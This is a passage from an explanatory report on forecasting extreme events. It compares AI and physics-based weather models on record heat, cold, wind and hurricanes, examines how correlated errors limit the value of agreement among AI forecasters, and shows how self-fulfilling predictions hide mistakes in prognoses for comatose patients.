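HRES generally scored best when Biegert and colleagues evaluated only the records that occurred. Under a score that can penalize a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss, the AI models did much better than HRES at longer lead times. When Biegert and colleagues recalibrated every model in the same way before scoring, HRES no longer had a consistent lead. They concluded that the models are about equally informative about extremes, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind, and differ mainly in how readily they forecast an extreme. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), which used the same kind of recalibration, found GraphCast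 and FuXi the most informative in most settings.

The better model for a decision-maker therefore depends on the action threshold. Compared with Aurora, HRES catches 26 more heat records per 100 but raises 88 more false alarms. If $C$ is again the cost of acting and $L$ the loss it prevents, each extra record caught gains $L - C$ and each extra false alarm costs $C$, so HRES is the better guide when

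$$26(L-C) > 88C, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \frac{C}{L} < 23\%.$$

An agency that opens cooling centers at a threshold of 10% should use HRES. Someone considering a step as costly as relocating the town, with a threshold of 25%, would do slightly better with Aurora. The calculation treats each forecast as a yes or no, which leaves out information that a probability would include.

### AI ensembles and record-breaking weather

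Newer AI models produce ensembles, so they can give a record some probability even when their average forecast is well below it. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar trouble with unprecedented events because they learn from the same historical data. Two studies from October 2026 found that the AI ensemble models generally beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, although the result depends on the type of weather and the reference data.

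In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two Google DeepMind systems, GenCast and WeatherNext 2 (the operational version of FGN), with a physics-based ensemble. They checked forecasts of heat over the world's land in 2022, made 12 hours to five days ahead, against the operational analysis. Of the records that occurred, 39–45% were hotter than every run in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. Three days ahead, the AI systems' Brier scores for records were 24% and 21% better than the physics-based ensemble's. Records happened about as often as WeatherNext 2's probabilities implied, but 48% more often than the physics-based ensemble's did.

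On 19 July 2022, London's temperature broke the city's previous record and exceeded every physics-based run made 36 hours ahead and every one made 12 hours ahead. But the AI ensembles, especially GenCast, gave substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one.

Forecasting centers usually correct their physics-based ensembles statistically before using them. A standard correction cut the share of records that exceeded every run in the ensemble to 9–16%, about the same as for the AI systems. It improved the Brier score for records by only 14%, so the AI systems still scored better, but by less than they did against the uncorrected ensemble.

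Which system did better also depended on the reference data. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records and the operational analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. Against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble was better at forecasting three days ahead whether a record would occur. Wessel and colleagues therefore checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, where the AI systems led again, by 7–19%. But about half of the station records were hotter than every AI run, perhaps partly because a forecast covers a whole grid cell while a station measures one spot. A council using the highest AI run as its worst case would still have underestimated the heat about half the time when a record was broken.

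Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, extended the comparison to cold and wind. They tested four AI ensembles (ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and a small version of GenCast) on forecasts for land outside Antarctica in 2022, made two to ten days ahead. Their main reference was ERA5, with records from 1979 to 2021, and their main score assessed forecasts of both the chance of a record and its size.

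| Improvement over the physics-based ensemble | Two days ahead | Ten days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Heat records | 18–34% | 2–10% |
| Cold records | 34–41% | 9–17% |

For wind records, three of the systems were 16–19% better two days ahead, but the small GenCast was 29% worse. The AI lead on heat grew to 55–62% for temperatures that exceeded the old record by two standard deviations of the yearly extremes. This is weak evidence because only 28 cases went that far beyond the record, and several may belong to the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble also overestimated the probability of such events about eightfold when judged against ERA5, which made it easy to beat.

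About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement in forecasting heat records two days ahead came from occasions when no record fell. When one did fall, its forecasts were 3% worse overall than the physics-based ones. Avoiding false alarms takes skill, but people who ask whether a model can foresee a disaster usually want to know whether it can predict the ones that happen. The evidence is better for cold far beyond the old record, where WeatherNext 2's error on the events that happened was about half that of the physics-based ensemble.

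Some of these results reversed when the forecasts were scored against the operational analysis. Three of the four AI systems were then generally worse than the physics-based ensemble on ordinary heat records, though most were better again on larger ones. Van Velthoven and colleagues also repeated the kind of comparison Zhang's team had made for single forecasts. On heat and cold records in 2020, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES against ERA5 but larger errors against the operational analysis. On wind records, HRES had smaller errors against both, so the earlier finding is best supported for wind.

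These studies are good evidence that AI models can forecast events that break local records. They don't show that the models can forecast an event unlike anything in their global training data, because a record in one place may be ordinary weather in another. The experiment with the missing cyclones is still the most direct test of whether they can, and nobody has yet repeated it with the newer ensembles.

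### Hurricane tracks and strength

Large-scale winds steer a hurricane, and these winds are rarely unusual, even when the storm itself is unusual. AI models therefore became good at forecasting tracks before strength. However, *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that while Pangu-Weather forecast tracks better than physics-based models overall between 2020 and 2024, it did worse on rare sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

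*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) examined 15-day ensemble forecasts for 178 tropical cyclones worldwide. Among the 41 storms from 2025 whose track forecasts could be compared, FGN gave the storm's actual positions a higher probability than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did for about 90%, and GenCast did so for 78%. Both AI systems underestimated the strongest winds relative to the operational analysis, especially in the first several days. The study included only cyclones that occurred, so it doesn't show how often the systems forecast one that never formed.

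Google DeepMind built a separate system, WeatherNext Cyclones, to forecast strength as well. Its developers trained it on both global weather data and a database of past cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that its track forecasts are as accurate as those the best global models make more than a day later. Its strength forecasts are better than those of HAFS, a specialized American hurricane model. The system has run live since June 2025, and forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center quickly adopted it. They compare its forecasts with those of other models and write the official forecast themselves.

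### Evacuation orders

In the United States, state and local officials order evacuations, usually based on the center's forecasts. Clearing a large coastal city can take two days or more, so an extra day of accurate warning may determine whether everyone gets out. A better track forecast also lets officials evacuate a shorter stretch of coast with the same level of safety.

Evacuees can go home after a false alarm, so officials can order an evacuation at a much lower forecast probability than they would need to relocate a town. But an evacuation can also cause irreversible harm, so they still have to weigh the risk of a false alarm. About 100 people died in the evacuation before Hurricane Rita in 2005, many of them from heat or in a bus fire.

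When the threshold for acting is low, forecasts that underestimate storms are more dangerous than those that overestimate them. Suppose a county evacuates its shoreline for Category 3 storms, which have winds of at least 111 miles per hour, and a model's wind forecasts are 10% too low. The model would forecast winds of 108 miles per hour for a storm that actually reaches 120, and the county would tell people to stay. Forecasters can correct a consistent error like this once they have measured it, but they can't do the same when a model wrongly predicts that a storm will weaken, as the retrained FourCastNet did.

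Officials also need the range of possible tracks. For Typhoon Bualoi in 2025, the runs of the physics-based ensemble split into separate groups a few days ahead. The average track of two groups can pass through a place that hardly any of the runs show to be at risk. Giving each county its own probability of dangerous winds and flooding would be safer, and the county could then compare that probability with the time and cost of evacuating.

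### Fields with no physics-based rival

AI weather models succeed partly because of physics-based ones. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that physics-based models help produce the AI models' training data, starting conditions and benchmarks. That data includes a reconstruction of the atmosphere every six hours since 1979, and nobody has an equivalent for world politics. Wars and pandemics are also too rare to provide thousands of test cases a year, as weather does, and governments, unlike the atmosphere, change their behavior in response to forecasts.

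Accuracy alone doesn't show that a model has learned the laws governing a system. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trained AI models to run the weather backward. This should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing erase information about the past, and small errors grow rapidly when a physics-based model runs in reverse. The AI models still made useful "forecasts" 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. They also lacked the butterfly effect, the very rapid growth of tiny disturbances in the real atmosphere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think that ignoring these small-scale disturbances may be one reason AI forecasts are so accurate. But accuracy achieved this way is weaker evidence that a model will behave correctly in conditions absent from its training data.

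Some of the testing methods also work outside weather forecasting. A developer can withhold the most extreme cases, retrain the model and see whether it forecasts them. This is feasible for a river or sepsis model but much harder for a large language model, because accounts of past wars and epidemics are scattered throughout its training text. An evaluator can also score every forecast, including those for quiet periods, rather than only the disasters the system predicted correctly.

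The river town can use the idea that similar events elsewhere can stand in for missing local ones. ECMWF's river model was trained on more than 18,000 basins, so the council can ask whether any with similar terrain and climate had a flood as large as the one it fears. If none did, the model's good average record is little evidence that it can predict such a flood, and it already tends to miss the rarest floods.

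The town's question also covers many years, but the weather forecasts above cover at most 15 days. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI trained on 100 simulated years could estimate how often extreme heat waves occur over France and the US Midwest in a simplified climate model. On its own, the AI's estimates were wrong even for heat waves expected once every few decades.

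They then used the AI only to pick out which physics-based simulations were heading toward a heat wave, and ran copies of those further. With 400 simulations at a time, this gave accurate estimates for events as rare as once in 50,000 years, while ordinary sampling was reliable only up to about once in 50 years. The test doesn't show that the simplified climate matches the real one, but a similar method might still suit the town. An AI would choose which storms to run through a physical model of the river, and the physical model would supply the probability of a flood.

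## Whether agreement between AI models is independent evidence

Agreement between AI forecasts adds little evidence if the systems were trained on the same texts and relied on the same reports. This could mislead a council deciding whether to relocate a town because of flood risk. A council that doubts one forecast can easily get two more, and if three systems from different companies all put the chance of a flood at about 30%, relocation will seem much better justified than it did with one.

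### Why averaging helps

Take a question with outcome $o$, forecasts $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and an average forecast $\bar p$. Then

$$(\bar p - o)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - \bar p)^2.$$

The squared error of the ensemble equals the average squared error of its members minus their spread, which is their average squared distance from the mean forecast. Suppose two forecasters give an event probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Each forecast is 0.1 away from the mean of 0.7, so the spread is 0.01, and the ensemble's squared error is $0.10 - 0.01 = 0.09$.

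The average therefore never does worse than its typical member. Disagreement doesn't by itself make an average more accurate, because two forecasters who both said 0.7 would also have scored 0.09. It helps only when it doesn't come with larger individual errors, which happens when the errors are partly independent and one forecaster's overestimate cancels another's underestimate.

If $n$ forecasters are unbiased and equally accurate, and the errors of every pair have correlation $r$, their average is as good as that of

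$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0 they are worth $n$, and with a correlation of 1 they are worth one. As $n$ grows, the figure approaches $1/r$, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand forecasters are worth slightly less than two independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for panels of AI models that judge other models' answers.

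### Correlated errors in language models

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The error on each question was the model's probability minus the outcome. The errors of the three pairs of models had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, with an average of 0.77. By the formula, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than 1.3. (Spiro gives 1.3 for the three models, but that is the ceiling.)

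These figures make the models look more alike than they are, because the randomness of the outcome adds the same error to every forecast of a yes-or-no question. Suppose two forecasters face a series of events that each have a 50% chance, and each tosses their own coin to decide whether to say 45% or 55%. Their forecasts are unrelated, but both are far too low when the event happens and far too high when it doesn't. The variance of each forecaster's error is 0.25 from the outcome plus 0.0025 from the coin. They share the 0.25, so the correlation between their errors is $0.25/0.2525$, or about 0.99.

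The Metaculus crowd's Brier score on the same questions, 0.084, allows a rough correction. If all of that was randomness nobody could have foreseen, removing it from the models' errors lowers their average correlation to about 0.52. The crowd must have made some mistakes, which would make the true correlation higher, but it may also have had newer information than the models, which would make the correlation lower.

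The models were also old and had no search tools. Systems that search might differ more if they find different articles, or less if they all find the same one. Some of the questions had resolved before the models finished training, so the models may have known the answers. Spiro flagged the 27% of questions on which all three models were nearly certain and right, but leaving those out raised the correlation only slightly, to 0.78.

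All three models gave "yes" too high a probability on average, by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points, which is the better evidence of a shared bias. Averaging their forecasts leaves a bias of 11 points. The correlation doesn't measure this bias, because the calculation subtracts each model's average error first. Spiro argues that the models inherited their biases from people, since the models overestimated probabilities on the same topics as human forecasters had before ChatGPT. That comparison covers only five topics, and the resemblance disappeared in later questions.

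Spiro also checked whether the human crowd's forecasts had moved toward the models' after ChatGPT's launch, and found no clear shift beyond what movement toward the right answer would explain. The test was too weak to detect a small effect, so a council that wants a human forecast as a separate opinion should still ask whether the forecaster consulted a chatbot.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used questions with fixed answers to avoid random outcomes. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Agreement was still some evidence of correctness, because accuracy fell to 63%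 when any model dissented.

| | Average correlation of errors | Three models are worth | Ten models are worth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts, as Spiro measured them | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| The same forecasts after the rough correction | 0.52 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Kohli's sentence judgments | 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

Using models from different companies hardly helped. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones. The most similar pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Some of the shared errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. Judging sentences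 is a different task from forecasting, so the exact figures may not apply to flood forecasts.

Averaging models' forecasts can still improve accuracy when their errors are highly correlated. Spiro's figures imply that the average of the three models' forecasts would have had a Brier score of about 0.150, compared with 0.161 for the best single model.

### Choosing models for an ensemble

The simplest ensemble is one model asked several times. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 with a search tool cut the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142. The error identity implies that unlimited runs would have lowered it only to about 0.141, because all runs share the remaining error. Averaging improved consistency much more, cutting the mismatch between forecasts for an event and for its opposite by 76%, compared with 7% for the Brier score. If ten runs of one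 system all give the town about 30%, chance variation between runs is small, but the forecast could still be badly wrong.

Adding a different model can help more. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, a study from the startup Mantic, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested which models to combine when a forecaster is limited to five forecasts per question. They used four standard models and one trained further on forecasting questions. They scored all 101 possible combinations in which no model supplied more than three of the five forecasts, using 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament.

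The best combination of models included the specially trained model twice and Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 once each. Without Grok 4, the score was about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but its forecasts differed most from the others'. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar forecasts that leaving out either one lowered the score by less than 0.1 points.

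Aitchison and colleagues compared the forecasts themselves rather than their errors, so random outcomes could not make the models look alike. However, the differences between teams are small, and the study gives no margins of error. The researchers also used the same 113 questions for choosing the best team and for scoring, which favors any model that happened to be lucky on them.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) used a statistical procedure to weight the forecasts of fifteen language models, which had no search tools, on 254 prediction-market questions. The procedure learned the weights from 160 older questions, and Douven tested it on 94 that resolved after all the models had finished training. Models whose errors were least like the others' tended to get larger weights (a correlation of 0.48), while accuracy made almost no difference (−0.08). The learned weighting had a Brier score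 of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for a plain average (lower is better).

Always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25. The plain average did worse than that, and the learned weighting did only slightly better. Some of the improvement may also have come from keeping forecasts near 50%, since almost any rule that does this will improve the score if the models are overconfident. One formula that used only the difference between two models' forecasts scored 0.243, but it can't give a probability below 27% or above 73%.

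Adding more forecasters can make an ensemble worse. Wilson reports that in Metaculus's summer 2026 contest, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −12.08 means giving the actual outcome about 11% less probability than the professionals did. Teams of 30 or more did worse than the top ten. In the spring round, the top-ranked bot alone scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten scored around −2. A small team may therefore have been better than one bot, but the differences were within the margin of error.

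The larger teams included weaker bots, so these results don't show whether those teams did worse more because the added bots were less accurate or because the bots made similar errors. Many of the bots were certainly alike. In the spring, Metaculus itself entered 65 that used the same prompt with different models or search tools. Roughly, the extra bots raised the average error of the individual forecasts by more than they increased the spread among those forecasts.

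### COVID-19 forecasts

During the pandemic, dozens of research groups sent weekly forecasts to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined them for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (Dudley and Eisenberg, 2026) compares the results with what independent models could have achieved. From April 2020 to November 2021, the combined forecast of deaths, which drew on 28 models, had 34% less error than a baseline that just repeated the latest figure. The best single model had 33% less error than the baseline, and the median model had 13% less.

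Dudley and Eisenberg calculate that 28 unbiased and independent models would have beaten the baseline by 97%, even if each one alone beat it by only 5%. The 97% figure is too high, because averaging 28 independent errors divides their variance by 28 but their typical size by only $\sqrt{28}$, or about 5.3. The error would therefore fall from 95% of the baseline's to about 18%, an improvement of 82%.

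Correlated errors can explain most of the gap between 82% and 34%. In the hub's forecasts of new cases, the models' errors had an average correlation of about 0.60, which makes 28 models equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. If every model were as accurate as the median one, their average should beat the baseline by about 32%, close to the actual 34%. The match is partly luck, because the calculation ignores bias and applies a correlation from forecasts of cases to a result from forecasts of deaths. The 82% was never achievable, because no model could have predicted some of the variation in each week's deaths, and that part of the error is the same for all of them.

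Most of the models also relied on the same counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. When Dudley and Eisenberg sorted the case models into three groups, the average correlation within a group was 0.82. They recommend that forecasting hubs reward a model for what it adds to the ensemble as well as for its own accuracy.

The ensemble was still useful because it did as well as the best model, and nobody knew in April 2020 which model that would be. Ensembles don't always match the best model. The agency's combined influenza forecast ranked second in 2021 and fifth of 17 in 2022.

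### Climate models that share code

Climate scientists have long debated how to count models that share code. Research centers often borrow components from each other, such as an ocean model, and some submit several versions of their own model. If every model gets equal weight, a practice critics call "model democracy", the most widely copied code has the most influence on the average.

Suppose five climate models project how much the peak flow of the town's river will rise by 2050. Three of them project a rise of 30% and share most of their code. The other two, which are unrelated, project 10% and 5%. The average is 21% if each model counts equally, but 15% if the three related models count as one.

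Some researchers would give less weight to near-duplicate models or use only one model from each family. Others answer that shared code doesn't reliably indicate shared errors, because a small change in how a model represents clouds can alter its projections considerably. Models may also agree because they all represent the physics correctly, so discounting all agreement would discard good evidence. Dudley and Eisenberg, citing a 2019 review by Gab Abramowitz and colleagues, point to climate and weather forecasting as examples of fields that deliberately seek variety in their models.

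AI weather models can share errors even if they have no code in common, because most of them learn from the ERA5 dataset. If ERA5 underestimates the heaviest rain in a valley, several models may agree on a forecast that is too low.

### Agreement and disagreement before an irreversible step

Suppose the council's hydrologists put the chance of a flood at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and an AI system is twice as likely to warn of a flood when one is coming as when one isn't. One warning doubles the odds to 2 to 9, a chance of 18%. Three independent warnings multiply the odds by eight and raise the chance to 47%, well above the 25% threshold for moving. But if the three warnings provide only as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones, they multiply the odds by $2^{1.2}$, or about 2.3, and the chance is only 20%.

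If the ceiling is 1.3 independent warnings, no number of similar systems could raise the chance to 25%, but if it is 1.9, five systems would be enough. The council therefore needs to know how similar its forecasters are. It should compare their data, methods and sources, because whether they come from different companies is a poor guide. A language model that uses news reports, a river model trained on gauge records and an engineer who has inspected the levee could all be wrong, but probably for different reasons.

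If three language models rely on the same engineer's report, the council should count that report once. Similarly, if ten systems copied a market price, as GPT-4.5 may have done on ForecastBench, their forecasts would agree but add no information beyond that price.

Forecasters can also agree because none of them has recent information. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) shows in a mathematical model that as shared information gets older, forecasts move toward the same long-run average, so disagreement shrinks while uncertainty grows. If the river's gauge failed five years ago, three systems might all use the historical flood rate. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) cites a related result by the economists Lahiri and Sheng that the spread of forecasts leaves out uncertainty about future shocks that would affect every forecaster. An upstream dam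 failure could be such a shock.

Disagreement between models can reveal errors that a single model makes confidently. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how likely one model's answer is according to a second model, and treats low probability as a sign of a likely error. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that combining disagreement between models with the variation in one model's own answers measured uncertainty better than using that variation alone. It warns that models with similar training data may disagree too little.

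Disagreement between models may be a weaker sign of error when they forecast distant events. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) tested an ensemble that predicts how physical scenes will develop. The rank correlation between disagreement and the size of the error was 0.56 for predictions one step ahead, but only about 0.2 for those 11 to 15 steps ahead. Most of the town's flood risk lies years away, and nobody has measured how well disagreement predicts errors over that period.

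Disagreement is a reason to delay an irreversible step if the forecasts fall on both sides of the threshold and waiting is reasonably safe. Forecasts of 10%, 30% and 50% average 30%, which favors moving over staying, but moving would be a mistake if the lowest is right. The council can use the delay to find out which evidence accounts for the difference. Forecasts of 40%, 60% and 80% are just as far apart, but all of them favor moving, so settling the disagreement would not change that choice.

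Residents who oppose the move could abuse this rule by commissioning a system that gives every river a 3% chance of flooding. It would disagree with any serious warning, and so could delay the relocation. Disagreement may show only that some of the forecasters are bad. Douven describes a similar criticism of research on crowds. The error identity can't prove that more varied crowds are more accurate, and in one set of forecasting data, a wider spread went with larger errors.

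Douven replies that the errors need to be independent, which researchers can measure separately from spread. Douven cites research on human crowds in which groups with less correlated judgments were more accurate, even after allowing for the accuracy of their members. The council should therefore choose forecasters with good records first, then use past questions to check whether they tend to make the same mistakes. The system that always outputs 3% would fail the first test if its record includes enough floods.

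*When AI Advisors Agree* recommends testing whether disagreement reveals anything beyond the difficulty of the task. Forecasting systems will probably disagree more about a mountain river that rises within hours than about a slow lowland one, but anyone would expect larger errors for the mountain river anyway. The council could compare past forecasts for rivers of similar difficulty. If those forecasts were no less accurate when the systems disagreed, disagreement alone is not a good reason for the town to wait.

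## Whether wrong forecasts can be found out after the action

Comparing past forecasts with what happened is a fair test only if acting on a forecast doesn't change the outcome. Moving a town doesn't affect the river, so a gauge at the old site will still show whether the flood came. But if doctors withdraw life support because a model predicts that a patient won't recover, the patient dies, and nobody finds out whether the prediction was right.

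Suppose a model marks 40 coma patients as having no prospect of recovery, but 10 of them would have recovered with continued care. Doctors withdraw treatment from all 40, and all 40 die. The hospital's records then contain 40 correct predictions, although 10 were wrong. If the doctors had continued treatment, the records would have contained those 10 errors, so acting on the model raises its recorded accuracy on such patients from 75% to 100%.

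The 30 correct predictions are no use as evidence either, because nobody can tell them apart from the 10 mistakes, as Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) point out in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* The opposite mistake is visible. If a model wrongly predicts recovery and doctors continue treatment, they and the family see the patient survive with severe brain damage. Doctors who regularly see only this kind of mistake may become more pessimistic over time. A model retrained on the hospital's records, where all 40 patients appear as deaths, may also become more pessimistic.

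### Good measured performance and harm to patients

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues proved in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) that a model can harm patients after deployment while its measured performance stays good. Their measure was the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

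In their example, a cancer center gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor is growing, then treats only the patients with the better forecasts, whose tumors grow slowly. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center has stopped treating the patients who benefit most. With invented figures for 100 patients of each kind, the result might be:

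| | Survivors, slow-growing tumors | Survivors, fast-growing tumors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center treats everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Center follows the model | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people die, and the model scores better because the two groups now differ more.

The proof assumes that doctors used to treat either everyone or no one, that they now treat only patients whose forecast is above a threshold, and that the mix of patients stays the same. The model uses a single yes-or-no feature, which splits patients into two groups. If it predicts something desirable, such as survival, and treatment helps both groups, the AUC can't fall after deployment. At a hospital that used to treat everyone, the group that loses treatment does worse even if the AUC rises, whereas the same rise at a hospital that used to treat no one would mean that the model had helped. The proof doesn't cover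 hospitals that already treat some patients and not others, as most do. It therefore shows that a model can do harm without its AUC falling, but not how common this is.

Calibration is more revealing, but only if someone checks it both before and after deployment. The cancer model gave patients with fast-growing tumors a 40% chance of survival, but only 20% have survived since it was deployed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model calibrated at both times has made no difference to patients, because either doctors treat the same people as before or their changes in treatment have no effect. Checking only after deployment can miss the harm. The coma model forecast no recoveries and none occurred, so it looks perfectly calibrated. If the cancer center refits its model to the new records, the model will forecast 20% survival and look calibrated again.

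A hospital therefore has to test whether patients do better when doctors use the model, because testing its accuracy on old or new records can't establish that it is safe. The best test is a trial that randomly gives some groups of caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other groups.

### Warnings that prevent the disaster

A self-defeating forecast has the opposite problem, because a useful warning looks like a false alarm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns doctors when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. If the model gives 100 patients a 60% chance and prompt treatment halves the risk, only about 30 will develop the problem, and the model will appear to have overstated the risk twofold. The hospital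 might then abandon the model, or refit it to give similar patients a 30% chance. Those patients could then fall below the alert threshold and miss the treatment that would have protected them.

They contrast this with a self-fulfilling forecast about a machine that takes over the work of the lungs. A hospital offers the machine only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives certain transplant patients a 9% chance, so they don't get the machine, and they die. After retraining, the model gives such patients a 0% chance. The machine may meanwhile have improved enough to save some of them, but the hospital can't find out.

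The same forecast can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating, depending on how people respond. If a government mobilizes its army because an AI system forecasts an attack, the mobilization might deter the attack or provoke it. The forecast would look like a false alarm if the mobilization deterred the attack, and correct if it provoked one.

Measuring the cause as well as the damage sometimes shows whether a forecast was right, even after people have acted on it. If the river town built a flood wall instead of moving, its streets might stay dry during the predicted flood. But the river gauge would show that the water had risen above the old bank, so the council could still tell that the forecast was right.

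### Withdrawal after cardiac arrest and brain injury

*Burying our mistakes* (2020) reports that as many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury follow a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,391 people treated at a Pittsburgh center for coma after cardiac arrest. Doctors withdrew treatment from 867 of them (36%) because they expected a poor neurological outcome, and those patients died. Another 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, in some cases perhaps after doctors had limited treatment. Only 620 regained consciousness and left the hospital alive.

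If none of those 1,431 patients could have recovered, the best possible recovery rate was 26%. If all of them could have, it was 86%. The records alone can't narrow that range, so 38 specialists reviewed the cases in groups of three or four and estimated each patient's chances with continued care. At least one specialist put the chance of waking and leaving the hospital at 1% or more in 64% of cases, but at 10% or more in only 14%. Everyone in the group gave an estimate of 10% or more in only 18 cases.

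These estimates are better than assuming that every death was inevitable, but nobody can check them. The specialists knew that the patients had died, and they had learned to judge such cases in a field where mistakes stay hidden. They gave each of 30 patients who had recovered a chance of recovery above 25%, but that doesn't show how well they judged the patients who died.

Studies of patients who were given more time find that some wake late. Paul, Bougouin and colleagues (2016), in *Delayed awakening after cardiac arrest*, found that of 194 Paris patients who woke, 56 did so more than 48 hours after doctors stopped sedation. In *Distinct Trajectories of Consciousness Recovery During Targeted Temperature Management* (2026), 12.9% of patients woke late, and during the first 48 hours they looked no different from those who never woke. *Differentiating Late Awakeners from Non-Awakeners in Comatose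 Cardiac Arrest Survivors* (2026) followed patients who were still in a coma at 72 hours, and 74.3% of those who later woke had good brain function at six months.

UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026) reports that more than a third of patients with severe brain injuries who were fully dependent three months after the injury had become at least partly independent by two years. Patients who recover well often don't follow commands until nearly two weeks after the injury, but US doctors often withdraw treatment within three days.

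Harvard Gazette's *Brain injured patients may be taken off life support too soon* (2024) describes a study of 1,392 patients at 18 US trauma centers. The researchers calculated how likely doctors were to withdraw treatment from each patient, which let them compare patients who died after withdrawal with similar ones whose treatment continued. They concluded that some of those who died might have survived. The comparison is sound only if the records include everything that influenced the doctors, since a doctor may have stopped treatment because of an unrecorded sign that the other patients didn't have.

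Withdrawal also depends on things other than the injury. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* (Abboud, Jutras and colleagues, 2026), a review of 81 studies, found that each additional year of age typically raised the risk of withdrawal by 2–6%. Most of the studies that examined race, nearly all of them American, found that doctors withdrew treatment from White patients more often than from others. These differences may partly reflect what patients and families wanted. But a model trained on the resulting deaths will learn which patients hospitals tend to withdraw treatment from, as well as which patients can't recover.

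### The 72-hour rule

*Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest* (2023) recommends waiting at least 72 hours before predicting the outcome, mainly because most patients who will wake have done so by then. Among patients who were not cooled to protect the brain, 64–88% of those who woke did so within 72 hours of their circulation returning. Some other patients die in the first few days despite full treatment. Waiting therefore makes many forecasts unnecessary and gives sedatives time to wear off.

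The same figures imply that 12–36% of patients who wake take longer than 72 hours. The true share is probably higher wherever doctors withdrew treatment early, because some patients who would have woken late died first. The 2025 European guidelines, which *The neurological phoenix* summarizes, also require agreement between at least two predictors, and prolonged observation if the outlook is unclear. At the Pittsburgh center, a quarter of the withdrawals for poor neurological prognosis came within 37 hours of the cardiac arrest.

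### How researchers have tested AI prognoses

*Prediction of outcomes after cardiac arrest by a generative artificial intelligence model* (Amacher, Arpagaus and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's predictions for 713 Swiss patients, based on sixteen facts about each, with the recorded outcomes. GPT-4's AUC for death in the hospital was 0.85, about the same as for three established medical scores. The doctors had not seen the predictions, so the predictions couldn't have been self-fulfilling. But the doctors knew the same sixteen facts, and most deaths among such patients follow the withdrawal of life support. GPT-4 may therefore have been predicting the doctors' decisions as well as the patients' ability to recover.

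Of the 229 patients GPT-4 predicted would die, 35 survived, an observed error rate of 15%. The real rate may be higher, since some of the other 194 might have lived with continued treatment. Even with an AUC of 0.85, a prediction of death that is wrong at least 15% of the time is no basis for ending someone's treatment.
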